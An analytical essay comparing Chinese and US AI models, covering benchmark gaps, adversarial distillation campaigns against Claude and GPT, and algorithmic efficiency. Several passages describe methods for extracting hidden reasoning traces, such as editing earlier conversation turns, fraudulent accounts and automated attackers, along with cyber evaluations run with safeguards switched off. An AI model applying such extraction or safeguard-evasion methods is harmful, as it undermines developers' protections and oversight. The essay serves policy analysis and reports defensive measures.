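Chinese models come closest to US models on questions with short, checkable answers and on popular commercial work such as web design. They are furthest behind on unfamiliar puzzles and on cyberattacks that need many correct steps in a row. The gap can also vary widely within a domain. GLM-5.3 matched the best US models at finding vulnerabilities but was far behind at exploiting them. In mathematics, V4 Pro was nearly level on contest problems, while Kimi K3 trailed an older US model on FrontierMath.

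*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US CAISI, shows how a long task can magnify a difference between models. The institutes gave the models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best US models. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest US models did so in 20 on average.

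Those figures overstate the difference in what the public can use. The two agencies switched off the closed US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results without safeguards are the right ones for judging which country's developers are ahead, but K3's practical lag may be shorter when the concern is what a criminal can do with a model.

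The gap can also change quickly on a single test. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3, about two months newer, scored 54.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended such a large improvement in its model's ability to build exploits.

### What a sound estimate has to report

A single percentage leaves out nearly all of the variation between benchmarks. The 2.7% gap from Stanford HAI and the 3% gap from Bloomberg Intelligence, which The Business Times reported in October, each come from one test, and neither shows how models would perform on PortBench or in a cyberattack. Stanford HAI itself notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

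A sound estimate should give the two models, the date, the exact version of the test and the settings, which can change what is being compared. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, requests that triggered a safety check went to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead, and these models produced about 4% of the output. For a combined index, readers need the weights, the share of private tests and the results by domain. They also need to know who ran the tests and which scores are estimates. CAISI's report on V4 Pro provides most of this information, so readers can work out how much three tests contribute to its eight-month estimate.

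Measuring the lag in months also requires a US model's score on the same version of the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 in September, but these scores aren't comparable because K3.1 Pro's is from version 5 and Sol's is from version 4.3. The match therefore doesn't show that K3.1 Pro, released in October, was about three and a half months behind Sol, released in July.

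## How much followers gain from distillation, and whether it can be stopped

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The dispute between the US and China is about distilling a competitor's model when its terms of use forbid it, which US companies call adversarial or illicit distillation. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by doing this, stopping it should put them much further behind.

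### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, stores the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each stored answer, one token at a time. For a question x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over all n tokens. The loss would be zero if the student gave every one of those tokens a probability of 1. In the classic version of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student also learns the probability the teacher gave to every other answer. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, so their student learns less from each answer.

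Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, are especially valuable as training data. They show the student model how the teacher found a solution, including mistakes it corrected, whereas a final answer shows only the solution. US companies now hide traces or show customers only a summary.

A teacher can also grade answers the student writes itself, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Hiding the teacher's reasoning traces does little to prevent this, because the student's developer needs only the scores.

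Distillation still takes computing power. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer collects and how much computing power is available to train it.

### What students have gained in experiments

An early test of distillation had discouraging results for followers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a stronger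 base model (the model before this extra training) helped much more than adding imitation data.

Reasoning traces gave much better results. For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, and another by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
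|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test and came within 10 points of a teacher with about 20 times as many parameters. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained by reinforcement learning alone needs enormous computing power and may still do worse than a distilled one. It added that moving beyond the current frontier may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

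A student model may need very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it think for longer, compared with 60% for the teacher. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave 53%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 than the 50% score. The 1,000 examples probably taught the student to work through problems at length using what it already knew, since so small a dataset can't have taught it much new mathematics.

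Both experiments favored distillation because the students were small, saw complete reasoning traces, and were tested on questions with short, checkable answers. A Chinese developer trying to match Claude is training a much larger model to carry out long tasks, and has to work around Claude's hidden reasoning.

A newer study, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026), is closer to that situation. OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was given the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other was given what customers normally see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. After the initial training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*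 (2026). After further training, it was ahead only with the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less.

OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results also suggest that a student can learn a lot from the outputs OpenAI doesn't hide. The study compares two kinds of distillation with each other, so it can't show how much either student gained over a model with no teacher.

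Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation greatly improved student models' agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected. It also reports that the students gained biological and cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject. But it gives no scores to support this.

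### When a student passes its teacher

A developer can select which of the teacher's outputs a student copies, so the student isn't limited to equalling its teacher, as it would be if it copied the teacher perfectly. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem 40% of the time. Eight independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸), so a student trained only on checked solutions learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. The developer can then train the student with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek found improved its distilled models further.

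A student can also start out stronger than its teacher. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), GPT-4 was trained on answers from a model at about GPT-2's level and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. GPT-4 could do this because it had already gained most of the ability in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A follower has to run and pay for that stage itself.

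Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a recent example of a student model outperforming its teacher. It scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In October, The Information reported that Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train it, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm it.

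### What US companies say Chinese developers took

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained to a US House committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google reported a smaller attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

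By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives its figures for the five whose exchanges it counted.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | nearly 5,000, plus a second group |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 |
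| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | not given |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | over 1,500 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi reran its customers' recorded sessions through Claude to make training data. Z.ai used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up its own reseller to collect them.

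Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the broadest claim in an advisory issued on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

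Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies list 12 US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later models in the V3 series, but then their dates are wrong. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although Moonshot launched K3 only five weeks after Fable 5's public release. That isn't impossible, but Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus models.

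OpenAI reported another case on 30 September, in which more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July. It had then found related activity by more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one organisation was behind all the activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The attempts peaked a week after Moonshot launched K3, so that peak can't explain K3's abilities.

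### The Chinese replies

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reported. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its base model on outputs from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Anthropic's accusations in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

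China's Commerce Ministry said on 27 July that the US accusations had no factual or legal basis and that Chinese companies had invested in basic research for years. It also said that US companies distil Chinese models (unwire.hk, *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾*, 2026). In at least one reported case, the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Critics also point out that US companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission, which bears on whether distillation is unfair but not on how much it helps.

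These replies don't address the account records that Anthropic says it has. Anthropic's evidence would be more convincing if outsiders could inspect it, but its descriptions are specific, and OpenAI independently suspects two of the same companies. Chinese developers very probably distilled US models on a large scale. It is much less certain how much this improved their models.

### 151 million exchanges and a training run

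The amount of data looks small for pre-training but large for distillation. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models in 2025. But the number of exchanges is almost 190 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

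The second comparison is more relevant, because developers use distilled data mainly after pre-training, when they teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. By that standard, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would already be a sizeable dataset.

Still, dozens of exchanges may yield only one training example, because an agent may need that many to finish a single coding task. Much of the traffic also had other purposes, such as answering customers or cleaning existing data. And the companies with the most exchanges don't have the best models. Alibaba had over six times as many as Moonshot, but in late November Tom's Hardware named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the leading Chinese model.

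### One input or the main one

The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer the importance of distillation from its scale and sophistication. Scale is weak evidence of importance, since a company may collect far more data than it can use well, especially if the data are cheap.

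Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks release schedules matter more than distillation. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and Chinese developers keep improving their scores in that time. He uses GLM-5.3 to show the limits of distillation. Z.ai trained it by reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of environments, and he argues that a company can't simply distil those environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale, or the algorithms that combine them. He also finds it odd that US companies asked the government for help when they had been slow to fix simple ways of extracting their models' reasoning.

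Lambert wrote this in August, and a report Anthropic published a month later weakens part of his argument. Anthropic says Z.ai had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments. A follower can therefore get some of its reinforcement learning material from a teacher model, although it still has to run the training itself.

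Anthropic also says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai had another US company's best model solve hacking challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results. That is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3's jump on ExploitBench was unintended. The jump is the best candidate for a specific gain from distillation. But Z.ai greatly extended the model's other training at the same time, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

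The only figure for the total effect supposedly comes from DeepSeek. According to one source in The Information's report of 25 November, DeepSeek staff estimated that their lag would grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if US companies blocked distillation completely. SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* relays that report, which is evidently the source of the nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware.

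In the simple model of spillover used earlier, halving spillover doubles the lag at which a follower settles, so if losing distillation would raise DeepSeek's lag from six months to nine, distillation provides a third of its spillover, and if the rise would be from three months to nine, two thirds. If the estimate is right, distillation is a major input, but DeepSeek would still be only nine months behind without it, well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for from tighter chip controls and an end to distillation together. The estimate deserves little weight because it is an unpublished guess that reached the public through a single anonymous source, but no other estimate separates distillation from other factors.

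### Hidden reasoning and other defences

US companies have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. In its September report, Anthropic said Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, the company also stopped new API accounts (accounts that connect software directly to the model) from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

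On 12 October, Anthropic described further measures, which include restricting the movement of reasoning data between accounts, filtering out attempts to extract reasoning, and imposing bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries on persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggested these measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but the company has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

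Distillers may still get plenty of data after a reduction of 90% to 99%. If the reduction applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 to 15 million would remain, more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1. But Anthropic's estimate of the reduction is for reasoning data, the most valuable kind, and a follower needs new data whenever the leader improves.

OpenAI strengthened its defences against attempts to extract hidden reasoning when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. In its internal tests, automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

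One company's defences can lead distillers to switch to another company's models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on distilling Claude Fable's cyber skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. DeepSeek and Moonshot also reportedly used GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. Developers in China and elsewhere have also bought records of other people's conversations with US models, a source of data that is hard to cut off.

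Restricting access to the model is safer. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. But restricting access gains a company little time if it soon releases a public model of about the same ability, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Governments have mostly issued warnings so far. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that solving the problem was ultimately a technical question, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a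 technical problem*. In September, the three agencies advised US companies to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable.

### Reports from China in November

Chinese researchers say the defences have made useful data harder to get. One told the technology outlet 36Kr that getting useful data could now take ten attempts instead of one, and that teams then had to filter and clean the results, according to unwire.hk. That would be a 90% reduction in useful data per attempt, the low end of Anthropic's range. Someone who works in the AI data business told 36Kr that the defences might hurt Chinese developers more than chip restrictions do.

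The Information's sources were gloomier. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company said "we're finished" and that many colleagues wanted to leave AI training. Employees of Chinese AI companies said the full reasoning of the best US models was becoming almost impossible to obtain. According to SBS, developers also said that US models gave shallower answers to suspicious questions or passed them to weaker models.

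These accounts come from a few anonymous people. They describe how hard it has become to collect data, but they don't show that any DeepSeek model has turned out worse. The nine-month estimate assumes a complete block, but Chinese companies are still finding ways to use US models. One employee described having a US model repeatedly criticise and correct the answers of the company's own model. This method uses the US model as an editor and grader, so it matters less that the US model's reasoning is hidden.

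Companies can also pay people to replace some of the distilled data. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are hiring specialists to write questions and training material in fields such as medicine, law and finance, according to CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026). An X user quoted by unwire.hk argued that some Chinese teams had neglected their own research because they spent so much time and money on distillation. If that is true, losing access to the models they distill could slow these teams at first but make them stronger later.

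### How to tell whether the defences work

Defences against distillation are meant to slow followers down, but a drop in extracted tokens shows only that a filter is catching something. A US company could measure the slowdown directly in a controlled experiment. It would train identical student models on the data distillers could obtain before and after the new defences, train another without a teacher, and publish the scores. OpenAI has already run part of this experiment.

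Outside attackers should test the defences too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper from August 2026, describes how researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after they reported the problem. This is better evidence that the defences work than a company's own test, but only for the attacks they tried.

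The effect on the lag will take longer to appear. OpenAI's stronger defences date from mid-November, so by early December no major Chinese model could have been developed entirely under them. The new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect two days after GPT-6.2's launch, so either the limits or the defences could explain a slowdown in 2027. If the defences are responsible, Chinese models should fall behind most in the skills that distillers targeted, such as agentic coding and tool use, and less in contest mathematics, where developers can check answers without a teacher model. A shortage of chips should slow progress more evenly. If Chinese developers still match new US models within eight or nine months, either distillers are getting around the defences or distillation mattered less than US companies think.

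## Whether algorithmic efficiency helps the follower or the leader

Chinese developers could eventually match today's US models even without further access to answers from Claude or GPT, because the computation needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. Better designs, training methods and data let developers reach the same score with fewer arithmetic operations. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, a follower can build last year's best model at half the cost, and the leader can use the same method to build a better model than any before it.

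### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers usually give algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a capability that took nine units of computation two years ago takes one today. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less computation seven years later. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such results depend heavily on the test and the target score. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more computation, so new methods seem to add little. Old methods may never reach a hard target with any realistic amount of computation, so nearly all the progress is attributed to new methods.

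For language models, the standard figure has been 3x a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the errors caused by limited model size and limited data. The researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, then fitted the growth rates to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is false, so the true rate could be much slower or faster than the estimate.

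A newer estimate uses the method behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, which averages 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the best models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Used separately, the three generations gave 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. A lower k means that computation explains less of the progress and better methods explain more.

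The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers only catch-up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For various scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI tracked the smallest training run that had reached each score. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distil the first model and already know that the goal is achievable.

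*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates ranging from 2x to 30,000x a year at individual score levels. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models have had more preparation for benchmarks. MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which the critic considered wasteful. The average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The two disagreed less than it seemed, since the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold reduction.

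Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price customers paid for a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which have thin profit margins because any company can sell them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a decline of about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against treating this as confirmation of the older 3x figure, because the new figure measures the cost of running a model and the older one measures the cost of training it. A follower has to pay for training first.

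| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a fixed error | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (recalculated later) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability, from the most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues | The same, from the models with the best methods | 9x | 3x to 40x |
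| MIRI | Smallest training run to reach a fixed score | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5x to 10x, about 3x of it from better methods | differs by benchmark |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. Its author, who worked on some of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks that several times a year is a safe description.

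### Reaching an old capability and a new one

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the most money, gets a better model for the same spending.

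Suppose the leader trains with 100 units of computation and the follower with 10, and a new method makes every unit ten times as effective for both. The follower now has the equivalent of 100 old units, so it can build what used to be the leader's best model with a tenth of the computation the leader needed. But the leader now has the equivalent of 1,000 old units, so the follower is still behind by a factor of ten.

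The formula from Ho and colleagues converts that factor into a difference in score. If two developers use the same methods, b is the same for both and the gap is k ln 10, or 0.39 on their scale. This equals about 9 points on the ECI, or between 7 and 11 depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026. The match is partly luck, since the Llama models are old and the real gap in computation is uncertain, but it suggests that a lack of computation could account for most of the gap. The formula also implies that faster progress in shared methods shortens the lag in months without reducing the gap in points.

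The exception is a task with a ceiling, where better methods can't improve the leader's nearly perfect model much and followers catch up, as they do on a saturated benchmark. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where a model keeps improving but users no longer benefit. Graylin claims that most customers won't pay extra for the last 1% or 2%, which would mean that much everyday work has reached such a ceiling.

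Elsewhere, the leader usually spends more as well. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best models has also risen, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per answer. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on that test at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates, which is roughly what one would expect from the access and performance effects.

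Efficiency figures also leave out some of the leader's advantage because they only measure progress after a model first reaches a capability. Hernandez and Brown argue that the larger advance often comes earlier, when better methods make the capability possible. Older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to reach it. The first developer to reach the capability has it to itself until the cost falls far enough for others.

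### Catching up with a tenth of the computation

If the follower has 1/R of the leader's computation and efficiency improves by a factor of r a year, the follower needs this many months to match the leader's present model:

T = 12 × ln R / ln r

The follower may also get more chips. If its computation grows by a factor of h a year, the denominator becomes ln r + ln h. The table uses a tenfold disadvantage, close to Parrack's estimate of the US advantage in AI computing power. The last column sets h at 4.1, the historical growth rate of training computation for notable models.

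| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait if the follower's computation stays constant | Wait if it grows 4.1x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6x | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16x | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60x | 7 months | 5 months |

Chinese developers have trailed by an average of seven months, and since GPT-4 they have taken four to nine months to match each leading US model. If computation stayed constant, only the 60x rate of efficiency gains would let them catch up that quickly, and that rate includes distillation and preparation for benchmarks as well as better methods. If the rate is 3x or 6x, something besides efficiency must have shortened the wait by many months.

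Growing computation, the obvious candidate, doesn't fit 2025 well. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) both took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. K2 Thinking scored 5.7 points higher, a gain of about 7 points a year. This happens to match what the 6x estimate implies for constant computation. The frontier was rising twice as fast, at 14 points a year, so a follower that improved only at K2 Thinking's rate would fall steadily further behind.

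By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had added about 12 more points in eight months, far faster than 7 points a year. Moonshot must have used more computation, learned more from other developers' models, or both. Concentrating on the tested skills could also have helped.

Another pair of models shows that general progress in methods may explain little of how a follower catches up quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and DeepSeek released an updated R1 on 28 May. Epoch AI scores them at 141.6 and 141.8, with almost identical margins of error, and puts their training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek had apparently matched Claude within about three months using an eighth of the computation. For general progress alone to explain this, efficiency would have to rise nearly 4,000-fold a year. Even at 60x a year, three months of progress would reduce the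 computation needed by a factor of only 2.8, and at 3x a year by only 1.3.

Most of the eightfold difference must therefore have another source. Developers differ greatly in efficiency at any one time. For example, xAI introduced Grok 3 a week before Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Grok 3 scored three points lower despite using roughly ten times as much computation. DeepSeek may have trained more efficiently than Anthropic, or it may have gained from distillation, which makes a model look efficient because the compute figure leaves out the training of the model it learned from. The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates its figure for Claude only "likely", and it gives the January and May versions of R1 the same total, although the May version scored higher and presumably needed some extra training. Models with equal ECI scores can also differ on particular tasks.

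### Gains that appear only at large scale

The arithmetic so far assumes that a new method helps everyone by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the most important methods helped large training runs much more than small ones. They compared LSTMs, a common type of language model before 2017, with Transformers, the design that replaced them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a factor of 352 for an early form of Transformer.

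A second gain that depends on scale came from a 2022 correction known as Chinchilla scaling. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and this reduced efficiency more as training budgets grew. Correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, while all the other improvements counted, apart from the two that depend on scale, contributed a factor of only 2.6 together. The total gain is about 3,360x from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer using 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only 20x over the same period.

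Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from better algorithms than small ones. The effect on the US–China gap is probably modest. In their extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year while computation grows 4.1x, so ten times as much computation roughly doubles the advantage. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would get a little under half the benefit. That is a real handicap, but far smaller than a university laboratory's, since Chinese developers who train models with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP already work at a large scale.

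More seriously, a follower that can't get more chips would gain far less than 3x a year if measured efficiency rose mainly because developers kept applying the same few methods at larger scales. The researchers show that a series of growing Transformers can seem to improve rapidly when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, which everyone already uses. If this explanation is right, the waits in the middle column of the last table are too short.

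The Chinese models of 2025 are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since they improved by nearly six points without much more training compute. Epoch AI sees the same pattern in AI models generally over the past year and thinks better data explains it more easily than scale. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are also very small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the researchers had to extrapolate their results to more than 10,000 times as much compute. They did not test changes in training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

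Earlier evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that changes in how steeply performance rises with scale contributed almost nothing to algorithmic progress. But that result comes from a statistical fit to models that differed in many ways, and Ho and colleagues later said they had too little data to test the question. A direct experiment is better suited to separating the effects of methods from those of scale, even if it covers only small models.

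*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs but offers another possible reason. Developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were planning larger and larger runs. If so, a developer short of chips could look for methods that work well with the chips it has. Chinese developers have a strong reason to try, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

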